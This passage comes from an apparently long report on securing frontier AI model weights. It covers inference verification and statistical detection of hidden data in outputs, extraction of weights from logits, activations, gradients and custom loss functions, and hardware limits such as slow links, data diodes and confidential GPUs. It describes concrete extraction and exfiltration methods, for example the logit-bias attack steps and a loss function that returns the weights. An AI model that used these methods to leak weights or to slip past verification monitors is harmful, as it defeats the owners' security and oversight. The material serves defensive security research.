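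Answers from a busy service may also vary more than answers from a laboratory machine. Researchers working on inference verification sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5% of the recorded points. Answers from a Llama model on the researchers' own machine branched at 0.2%.

### How much room the check leaves

A thief who wants to avoid flags can choose only among the tokens that would pass. If *n* tokens would pass at some position, the choice carries at most log₂ *n* bits. In most positions, only one token would pass, so the choice carries no information.

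The designers tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was under 0.09 bits per token, less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits. Fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens received the most serious flag. The designers say this would slow a thief more than 200-fold, so a two-day theft would take over a year.

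The figure of 200 overstates how much verification slows a thief, because it assumes the thief could otherwise send 17 bits per token. Text carrying that much hidden data would be gibberish, and a perplexity filter would catch it. The compression experiments described earlier reduced chatbot text to about 1.4 bits per token, which is a better guide to how much a natural-looking answer can hide. From that rate, verification slows the thief about 16-fold.

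The limit assumes a thief who knows the seed and uses every spare choice perfectly, and a real thief would probably do worse. If the thief doesn't know the seed, the designers' simplified calculation puts the limit at around 0.02 bits per token. The slowdown also depends on the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on six models with ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker also chose the prompts.

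At 0.085 bits per token, Gemini 4 Neon's estimated text output could carry about 7.4 GB of hidden data per day. A thief who could collect every answer would need two weeks instead of 1.7 hours to get 100 GB. If Google also kept the model's reasoning internal and spread the service over ten sites, as in the earlier example, a thief at one site would need about a year and a half. That is much closer to the five-year target than compression alone could get, though the estimate excludes images, voice and video.

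### What the company has to trust

Verification moves the trust from the inference server to other machines and procedures. It depends on these assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly, and the thief hasn't taken it over.
- The gateway records everything that leaves, nobody can change the records afterwards, and every outgoing message answers an incoming one.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
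- The thief can't choose the seeds. Otherwise the thief could influence the answers while every token still matched.
- No other route out exists, such as the timing of the answers.
- The verification server doesn't become a new way out. It holds a copy of the weights, but it needs to send out only its verdicts, so the company can cap its output very tightly.

The last assumption is the easiest to meet. If the server checked 10,000 answers a day (an invented figure) and sent out one bit about each, it would take more than 200,000 years to send out 100 GB.

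Complete records are harder to guarantee. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between the machines and the outside world. Each tap would compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the passing data, so an auditor could later demand the original data and tell whether anyone had changed it. Running the model again can't check the timing or technical headers of messages, so the design also includes a gateway that removes signals from them. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

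### Adding up weak evidence

A single flag is weak evidence that an answer contains hidden data. If 0.01% of honest tokens receive a serious flag, about one in twenty honest answers of 500 tokens will contain one. A company therefore has to combine the evidence from many answers, and the original proposal left open how to do this. Running an ordinary statistical test after every answer doesn't solve the problem, because even if each test has only a 1% chance of a false alarm, the company will soon get one.

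*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses an e-process, a running total of evidence that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next answer will contain a suspicious mismatch. If the server is honest, the odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain anything, and the chance of the total ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, no matter how many bets are made. The company can therefore check the total after every answer and raise the alarm when it reaches $200.

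Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch (an invented figure). Each answer with a mismatch multiplies the winnings by 3, and each answer without one multiplies them by 7/9. With an honest server, the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

If tampering raises the share of such answers to 30%, the winnings typically grow by about 17% per answer and reach $200 after about 35 answers.

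The real method runs seven of these games at once and averages the winnings. Each game ignores mismatches where the gap between the two leading tokens was below a threshold. The threshold differs between games, so some detect frequent small deviations and others detect rare large ones. The size of each bet depends only on earlier answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk of underestimating how often honest servers disagree, which brings the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

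They tested the method on four open models, using 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each setting. They drew the sequences at random from a pool of 250 recorded answers. One simulated thief couldn't see the seed. The other could, and deviated only where an honest server might plausibly have done so, at three different leak rates:

| Model | Honest tokens that don't match | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: sequences caught at the slow / medium / fast rate |
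|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% / 0% / 2% |

The slow rate was 0.007–0.010 bits per token, the medium rate 0.017–0.026 and the fast rate 0.030–0.047. In every sequence, the method detected the thief who lacked the seed, and it never raised a false alarm.

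The two models on which the better-informed thief escaped are both mixture-of-experts models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that a small rounding difference can change which parts of such a model handle a token, and so make the results differ more. Four models are too few to confirm this, but if it is true, it matters a great deal because most frontier models use this design.

These leaks carry little data per token, but they can add up quickly across a large service. At Gemini 4 Neon's estimated volume, 100 GB would leak in 38 days at the fast rate found on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in less than six months at the slowest rate. A 256-bit key would take only about 40,000 tokens to leak at the slowest rate.

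However, 250 answers is a tiny sample for a large service, and the method estimated the honest mismatch rates from just 125 answers per model. With so few, it must allow for the possibility that a mismatch that never occurred in them might still turn up in 5.6% of honest answers, so a thief could cause many such mismatches without being detected. A company could use millions of answers and set much tighter rates. Some slow leaks would then probably show up, although a thief who exactly imitated the honest pattern of mismatches would stay hidden however long the company watched.

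Checking a real service would also be harder because the test servers handled one request at a time, which avoids a major source of noise. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the customers' questions, the chips and the software stay as they were during calibration. A company would have to recalibrate whenever these changed, using servers it was sure nobody had tampered with.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising the alarm at the first token flagged as serious under the original scoring rule. This produced false alarms in almost every honest sequence and never caught the thief without the seed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original proposal never recommended acting on a single flag.

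### Removing the noise

A company could avoid much of this statistical work by making honest servers produce identical results. Only one token would pass at each position, so the choice of token would carry no information. *LLM-42* (January 2026), a paper on reducing the overhead of such deterministic inference, described it as "largely confined to debugging and verification" because of that overhead. In one of its examples, a single request that needed determinism cut the speed of everything the server was processing by 56%.

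The slowdown from deterministic operation shrank quickly during the year. *CoRun* (2026) reported 15–324% more output than the earlier method on three large models. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had added deterministic modes by September. *Detent* (2026), from November, describes a version that runs at close to normal speed.

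*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that special modes may not be necessary. Ordinary software on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the person checking knew five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the server handled together at each step. Only the last changes while the service is running, and recording it takes one number per step. The method failed for a few models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, because part of their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

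Even if recomputed answers could be made to match the originals exactly, the company would need complete records, trustworthy seeds and unpredictable checks. But a single mismatch in a checked answer would be strong evidence of a fault or tampering, and the thief could not blame it on rounding.

### What the checks cost and who uses them

The size of the weights also makes checking easier, because smuggling them out would take many answers. With two bytes hidden in each token, 100 GB would fill 100 million answers of 500 tokens each. A company that checked one answer in 10,000 would examine about 10,000 of them. The designers of inference verification estimated that one verification chip for every 200,000 inference chips would be enough if at least 1% of answers carried hidden data.

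A thief who used a smaller share of the answers would be harder to find. Cankaya calculated that if 0.1% of answers carry hidden data, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of including at least one of them. With a program that imitates the AI chips' rounding, about 30 ordinary processors could check that many answers from a large model every day, allowing for a tenfold overhead. These estimates assume that the check detects any hidden data in the answers it covers, so they don't apply to a thief whose changes are small enough to pass as noise.

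Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model would give stronger guarantees, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Companies also have an everyday reason to run these checks, because the same comparison finds bugs. A bug that stopped Anthropic's servers from picking the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks, and some English-speaking users got stray Thai or Chinese characters. In their tests, Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens that a server was running a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

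Anthropic is the only frontier company known to have tried inference verification on its live service. Its employee Keri Warr co-wrote both *DiFR* and the e-process paper. In October 2026 Anthropic reported building a prototype that runs on production inference and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all of its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already revealed one very rare, harmless error.

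## How much of the weights can be recovered from activations, gradients and fine-tuning?

Even a server that nobody has tampered with reveals information about the weights, because it calculates every result from them. Someone who collects enough results could treat the weights as unknowns in a set of equations and try to solve for them. How feasible this is depends mostly on what the interface returns.

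An attacker can learn little about a model's weights from its text output, because each token shows which option was selected but not how close the alternatives were. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, knew of no way to recover a model's full set of logits through an API that doesn't let users adjust them.

### Logits and the last layer

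A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers produce a list of *d* numbers, *h*, and the model multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W* *h*

The result, *z*, is the list of logits. The number *d* is the model's hidden width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, every list of five logits is a weighted sum of the same two columns of *W*. After seeing two lists that are not multiples of each other, an outsider could write any third list as a combination of them, and would know that the width is 2.

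Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack:

1. Send the model more than *d* different prompts and put the logits for each into one column of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *W* *H*, where *H* contains the hidden lists that the outsider can't see.
2. Calculate the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to it. About *d* of them are large and the rest are close to zero, so counting the large ones gives the width.
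3. Use the same calculation to get a matrix equal to *W* *G*, where *G* is an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix.

The outsider can't find *G* from the logits, because multiplying *W* *G* by *G*⁻¹ *H* gives the same logits as multiplying *W* by *H*, so they recover the last layer only in an unknown coordinate system.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also had a "logit bias" setting that let users raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. If someone raises token *i* by a large amount *B*, it appears in the top five next to the usual favourite, *R*. With *y* for the log-probabilities that the API returns:

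*zᵢ* − *z_R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

Each query reveals four logits in this way, and repeating it for the rest of the vocabulary reveals them all. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
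| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness. Their data gave a width of about 4,600 for gpt-3.5-turbo, but widths are usually powers of two, so they suspected that some faulty outputs had inflated the figure and guessed 4,096.

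The last layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 16,384 (an assumed figure, used from here on), *W* has 1.6 billion weights, or 0.08% of a model with two trillion. The attack needs at least 16,384 lists of logits at 200 KB each, a total of 3.3 GB, which is also the size of *W* at 16 bits per weight. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the earlier layers, because the calculations there aren't linear.

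### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the attack became public. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough if users can still set a logit bias. They can raise a token's bias until it overtakes the most likely token, and the amount needed reveals the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack costs about ten times as much when users can't combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI seemed to be relying on this kind of expense, but that most of it falls on the first person to do it. Once someone has worked out which outputs a model can produce, they can share the result, and anyone who has it can reconstruct all 100,000 logits for a new prompt from about *d* of them.

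Descriptions of what APIs return today differ somewhat. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) says OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the top token's log-probability. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 log-probabilities as the usual maximum. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) says most providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model picked and don't offer logit bias.

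Ellis and colleagues showed that even this is enough to estimate the width. Their attack, NightVision, uses prompts, such as strings of emoji or Braille, that make the model's next token almost random. After enough repetitions, many of the same tokens have come up under every prompt, and their log-probabilities form a matrix like *Q*. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack also times the model's responses to long prompts, which gave the number of layers and the total size to within about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters.

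NightVision typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and it would reveal only information about the architecture, not any weights.

The fixes apply to customers, but under RAND's alternative A, an interface for a company's own staff may return all the logits. They could then recover the last layer by the original method.

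### Activations

Activations are more dangerous because they can make the weights easy to recover. Suppose an interface shows the numbers that enter one of the model's matrices, *x*, and the numbers that come out, *y* = *M* *x*. Each pair gives one linear equation for every row of *M*, so 16,384 pairs with linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix, using school algebra on a large scale.

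*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proved how much seeing the activations helps for simple networks made of fully connected layers. If only the final outputs are visible, a little over twice as many queries as the network has weights are enough to determine what it computes. If every layer's activations are visible, the number of queries only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000, that is about 1,000 queries instead of 20 million. The proof requires an activation function (the non-linear step after each matrix) that can be undone, so that each layer becomes a set of linear equations. It doesn't cover complete transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

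Recovering the weights now takes fewer queries but the same amount of data. Each query to that ten-layer network returns 10,000 numbers, so 1,000 queries return ten million, which is the number of weights.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) studied feed-forward blocks from real language models. Each layer of a model contains such a block, which multiplies its input by two matrices, combines the results and multiplies by a third. They could choose a block's inputs and see its outputs, but not the intermediate values. They measured how the output curved as the input changed, and compared the outputs for *x* and −*x* to separate the matrices.

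With high-precision arithmetic, they reproduced whole blocks, or large parts of blocks, from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with errors well under 1%. In four tests at lower precision, including the 16-bit formats that language models commonly use, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and they never recovered every stored weight exactly. They say that working out a block's responses from the whole model's outputs is an unsolved problem. But a research tool that let users insert their own activations into the middle of a model and read the result would make solving it unnecessary.

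### Why gradients reveal more per query

The model *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ − 2*x*₃ has three weights. Each output is a single number, so someone who sees only outputs needs three queries to work out the weights. The gradient with respect to the input is (3, 5, −2), so a single query that returns the gradient reveals all three.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of *n* neurons. They used neurons of a common type called ReLU, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged:

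*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* max(*Aᵢ* · *x*, 0)

The gradient is the sum of *wᵢAᵢ* over the neurons that are switched on. As the input moves along a straight line, the gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, then changes by that neuron's *wᵢAᵢ*. A binary search finds the switching point, and subtracting the gradients on either side gives the neuron's weights up to a sign, which a few more queries can determine.

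For a network with *d* inputs, the method needs about *n* log *n* queries, while a method that sees only outputs needs at least about *dn*. Milli and colleagues showed that no method could do much better, because the network has *dn* + *n* weights and each gradient contains only *d* numbers. They also tried training a copy to match the gradients. On image classifiers, this needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than training a copy to match the outputs.

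### How far exact extraction has got

An attacker without access to gradients can approximate them by changing an input slightly and comparing the outputs. Cryptographers have developed this technique into a small research field since 2020. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) fully extracted trained ReLU networks with several hidden layers from their numerical outputs.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered the weights of networks that returned only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". The boundary between two labels bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so they could work out each neuron's weights from the bends. The networks recognised pictures of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. Such agreement doesn't prove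 that the weights match, a general caution that Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) give in *Extraction meets Distillation*.

The largest network in Shi and Fu's account of earlier extraction work had 1.2 million weights. A model with two trillion is more than a million times larger. Size is only one of five obstacles that Carlini and colleagues listed in 2024, and others have begun to fall:

- **Activation functions:** the methods required ReLU, which most language models don't use. A 2026 paper that Shi and Fu cite covers two common alternatives.
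- **Inputs:** language models accept tokens, and nobody can change a token slightly. RAND's forward function accepts any list of numbers in place of a token, so this obstacle disappears for its users. Its backward function also provides gradients directly.
- **Architecture:** existing methods couldn't handle attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate one token to another, or some other standard components. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) broaden the range of networks, but not to complete transformers.
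- **Precision:** production models round their results, which hides small differences. Shi and Fu's lower-precision tests suggest this still matters a lot.

None of these attacks comes close to working on a frontier model. But RAND's interface for trusted researchers would make some of the attackers' work easier, and it is risky to assume the remaining obstacles will last for a model's lifetime.

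### Counting what an interface releases

There is one limit that no clever method can beat. If a thief needs 1 TB of information about the weights, and the server is honest, the answers must add up to at least 1 TB. At 16 bits per number, a list of 16,384 activations takes up about 33 KB, so the thief needs at least 30 million of them. The same calculation works for other kinds of output:

| What the interface returns for each token | Size | Fewest tokens that could carry 1 TB | Time at 100 tokens per second |
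|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | Up to 17 bits | 470 billion | 150 years |
| One list of activations, or of gradients for the input | 33 KB | 30 million | 3.5 days |
| All the logits | 200 KB | 5 million | 14 hours |
| One list of activations from each of 100 layers | 3.3 MB | 300,000 | 51 minutes |

The last column uses RAND's example of a limit at SL3. For anything richer than text, the months of delay that RAND expected would have to come from the difficulty of solving the equations, and nobody has proved that they are hard to solve.

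RAND suggested a cap of 400 KB per hour for people who run their own code. Under that cap, they could extract only about 12 lists of activations per hour, and 1 TB would take 285 years in every row of the table.

The counts are lower bounds on what an attack would need, because much of the data may repeat what the thief already knows. For example, once the thief has recovered the last layer, each new list of 100,000 logits contains no more information than the 16,384 numbers it was computed from. The thief also needs a way to solve the equations, and no such method is known for a whole large transformer unless the interface exposes enough activations to make the equations linear.

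The bound also depends on how much the thief needs. With an effective size of 100 GB, all the times shrink by a factor of ten. Someone who only wants a model that behaves similarly can train an imitation on the original's answers without recovering any weights.

A cap that protects the weights would make RAND's fine-tuning functions nearly useless. A small job with one million tokens needs a list of activations and a list of gradients for each token, or about 66 GB. At 400 KB per hour, transferring that would take nearly 19 years. The company therefore has to calculate the error inside the enclave, and someone has to decide which formulas the enclave will accept.

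### Loss functions that the caller writes

As RAND warned, a loss function written by the caller can read out the weights, because training software often passes them to it. Many researchers use the weights there to compute a penalty on large ones, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on any one weight. A function that can sum the squares of the weights for this penalty can also return the value of an individual weight.

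A single call can also return several weights at once. A 64-bit result can hold sixteen 4-bit weights, so 125 billion calls would reveal a model with two trillion weights. At a million calls per second, this would take about 35 hours.

If the interface returns gradients for the weights as well, a thief needs only one call. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared weights:

*L* = ½ Σ *wᵢ*²  so  ∂*L*/∂*wᵢ* = *wᵢ*

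The "gradient" is then the complete set of weights. A reviewer might not even notice, because this is a standard penalty.

Hiding the weights from the caller's loss function only partly protects them. If the function has access to activations, it can return any activation the caller wants, and with enough of them the equations for the weights become linear. If it has access only to logits, it can return them one at a time. In both cases, restricting the types of request no longer prevents the caller from extracting these values, though an output cap still limits how quickly they can be extracted.

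### What ordinary fine-tuning returns

A fine-tuning service with a fixed loss function is much safer. What it reveals depends on what comes back to the user.

Most fine-tuning services report the loss so that users can tell whether training is working. With the usual loss function for language models, the loss on a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. So a service that reports losses also reports log-probabilities, even if the company removed them from its main API. A user could submit the same prompt with each possible next token and reconstruct all the logits, if the service measured the losses before training changed the model. Reporting only the average over a batch doesn't prevent this, because the user can fill the batch with copies of one example.

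An adapter contains more. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses *W* + *AB*. The adapter therefore contains the change and not *W*. But the change depends on the model's internal calculations. Training usually starts with *A* at zero and *B* random. After one step of simple training on one token, with step size *η*:

*A* = −*η* *g* (*B* *x*)ᵀ

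Here *x* is the list of activations entering the matrix and *g* is the gradient at its output. A user who gets the adapter back learns *g*, apart from its scale, and a few combinations of the numbers in *x*. After thousands of steps on varied text, these contributions mix together, so it would be sensible to require a minimum number of training steps.

Based on size alone, a thief would need at least 10,000 normally trained adapters of 100 MB each to recover 1 TB of weights. A thief who could also write the loss function could train each adapter to store a different piece of the weights, and 10,000 would be enough. The simplest protection is to keep adapters inside the enclave and let users run the adapted model through the normal interface.

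Finlayson and colleagues explain how people can also infer what kind of update a model has received by comparing its outputs before and after. If the logits change but remain mixtures of the same columns, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or part of the model before the last layer. If the columns change slightly, in the restricted way an adapter would change them, the update was probably LoRA. A larger change to the columns suggests that the company fine-tuned the whole model. The comparison reveals hardly anything about the weights, but Finlayson and colleagues saw it as useful for customers who want to detect unannounced changes.

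Comparisons reveal more when the original model is public. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work on models that combined a public main part with a private last layer. An outsider can run the public part to get *H*, so the coordinate system is known, and can then solve *Q* = *W* *H* for *W* exactly.

### What the defenses cost

Returning fewer logits is easy and stops last-layer extraction through the API, but some customers use logit bias to control a model's output or force it into a certain format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that returning fewer logits does little to prevent imitation.

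If the server adds fresh random noise to each answer, someone can repeat a query 40 times and average the answers, which makes the noise about six times smaller. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the noise from the model's hidden state and a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so averaging repeated queries doesn't reduce it. They report that one version hid the model's width from every attack they considered while keeping output quality high.

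Their noise is also compatible with inference verification, since a verification server with the key can reproduce it. But it would prevent researchers from averaging away the errors in their measurements. The defense was designed for logits, and there is no evidence yet that it would protect activations or gradients.

Budgets work best when they count bytes, because a limit on the number of queries counts a single token the same as a 3.3 MB set of activations. Per-person budgets are easier to enforce on staff, whose identities the company knows, than on the public, who can open many accounts. Under RAND's quota of 1 GB per month, a researcher could take out about 30,000 lists of activations, nearly enough to solve for one 16,384-by-16,384 matrix. A model with two trillion weights contains the equivalent of about 7,500 such matrices, so a single researcher would need more than 600 years to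 recover them all at that pace.

Fixed loss functions hinder research the most, because inventing new ones is part of the job. A company could offer a menu of standard functions and review additions, but each review takes time, and approved operations might still leak data in combination. Thiergart and colleagues suggest restricting the chips to a small set of larger, fixed programs and verifying that none of them can leak the weights, alone or together. This would make the software harder to build, and researchers with new ideas would have to wait for someone else to write and verify the programs.

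## What hardware can enforce the limits?

An output cap that runs as software on a server works only until someone takes over the server. An attacker with administrator rights can change a speed limit with one command, then alter the traffic counters to hide it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a software monitor for the traffic between AI servers in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* and described it as "trivially spoofable". They thought an average developer could fool it without much effort, let alone a state.

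A company that expects state attackers therefore has to enforce the limit with hardware the server can't reconfigure. This could be the cable that leaves the enclave, a separate device on that cable, or the AI chip itself.

### Slow cables and simple gateways

The simplest hardware limit is a connection too slow to exceed the cap. The five-year cap calculated earlier, 55 MB per day, is about 5,100 bits per second, which old serial cables could handle. A serial line running at 4,800 bits per second, with the usual two extra bits per byte, delivers 41 MB per day, so transferring 100 GB would take six and a half years.

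The speed of a serial line is normally a software setting at each end, so an attacker who controlled both ends could raise it. To prevent this, the company could put a small device on the line that forwards data at its own fixed speed. The device doesn't need an operating system or have to interpret the data, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they could check a modern server.

A gateway, such as the FPGAs and ASICs that RAND recommended, also checks whether each message is a permitted type of request. This check makes the gateway more complicated and still doesn't reveal the purpose of a well-formed message. An attacker who had tampered with the servers before delivery could hide commands in ordinary-looking questions and collect the results from ordinary-looking answers, although the speed limit would still apply.

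The company also has to decide where to put these devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, by Cankaya and colleagues, proposes network taps that monitor a whole cluster at the data centre's outside link. This requires only a few devices to build and inspect, but a thief can still move data freely inside the cluster. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* instead proposes limiting the outgoing connection of each "pod", a group of machines just large enough to run a model of a certain size. Its example is a rack of 72 chips for a model with an estimated six trillion parameters. Someone who breaks into one pod can't use the others' allowances, but the company has many more devices to maintain.

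### One-way links

A data diode, or one-way link, is often an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can make it send anything back.

A diode pointing into an enclave suits backups because the company can send in new checkpoints at full speed, and the link can't carry anything out. It can also bring in training data and code. Because the sender never receives an acknowledgement, engineers usually send extra data so the receiver can repair errors.

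A data diode carries data in only one direction, so an AI service, which has to receive prompts and send answers, would need two. A fast inbound link and a slow outbound one would suit services whose inputs are much longer than their outputs. A diode doesn't limit how much data it carries, so the outbound link would still need a cap.

NIST's catalogue of security controls mentions hardware that enforces one-way data flows. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce that text in the SL5 Standard, but their own additions don't require data diodes.

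### What traffic measurements say about feasibility

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured how much data AI servers exchange during different kinds of work. They wanted to know whether slow links between servers could let a company prove that it was serving customers and not training a large model. Their test cluster had two servers with two GPUs each.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
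| Training | 2–3 GB per second |
| Training with DiLoCo, a method that exchanges data rarely | Bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Bursts of up to 700 KB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB per second |

A limit of 1 MB per second would allow all of the paper's inference tests to run while making training impractically slow. But it would be far too loose to prevent the theft of weights, because a thief could copy 100 GB in 28 hours. It allows 86 GB per day, about 1,600 times the cap that would make copying 100 GB take five years.

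Real services would have trouble staying within even that limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used published benchmarks to estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, would output around 1.4 MB of text per second at full load. So although a device that enforces a limit is fairly easy to build, a busy service would need a limit too high to protect the weights for long.

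The experiment also exposed practical problems. Loading the model onto the servers exceeded the limit, and at 1 MB per second a 1 TB model would take 12 days to load. An enclave can avoid this by capping only outgoing data. The monitor took readings every 15 seconds, so someone could hide short bursts between readings. A hard limit on the connection wouldn't have this weakness. The monitor also didn't cover the servers' management networks, which a thief could use to copy the weights out.

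Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a group called Amodo moved the limit off the server in 2026 by prototyping a limiter that uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. This limiter is harder for a compromised server to tamper with, but the card also runs software and needs its own protection.

### Keeping the weights encrypted outside the chip

A limit on the network can't stop someone in the data centre from reading the weights directly from a server. Chip makers address this with trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. The company stores the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a TEE that can prove what software it is running. This proof is called attestation.

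On Nvidia's GPUs, the process works roughly as follows:

1. An Intel or AMD processor starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the server's operating system and administrators can't read.
2. The GPU starts up, accepting only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and security settings.
3. The virtual machine checks the report and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU.
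4. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a shared area of memory. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them internally.
5. The GPU does its calculations and encrypts the results before returning them.

The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hardware firewall protects them by blocking outside access to most of the GPU's memory. Nvidia considered it too impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the memory, so it did not design the GPU to prevent that attack.

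A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights from the machine around it, but not from the software running inside it. If attackers get their own code approved, or take over the approved code, they can read the weights and send them out, and encryption would hide the theft from the data centre's staff. A company therefore needs an output cap as well as a TEE.

The protected area has grown with each generation of Nvidia chips. In the Hopper generation, up to eight GPUs could work together in a protected mode, but data travelled between them unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Nvidia said it had removed the encryption to improve performance. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts these connections too, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026,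 extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts the speed at up to 98% of an unprotected system's. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers were adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

A rack-sized TEE could hold a model with trillions of parameters, which is too large for a single GPU, but it has many more parts to verify. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

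These systems are hard for outsiders to check because much of the design is secret. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to piece together how Nvidia's protection works from patents, talks and experiments on the H100, a Hopper chip. They point out that the GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine, so anyone who breaks into that machine can also undermine the GPU's protection. Researchers have found many flaws in the Intel and AMD technology behind such machines.

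### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the stolen keys can also defeat the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, which can leave a customer's work running without protection. Two attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before.

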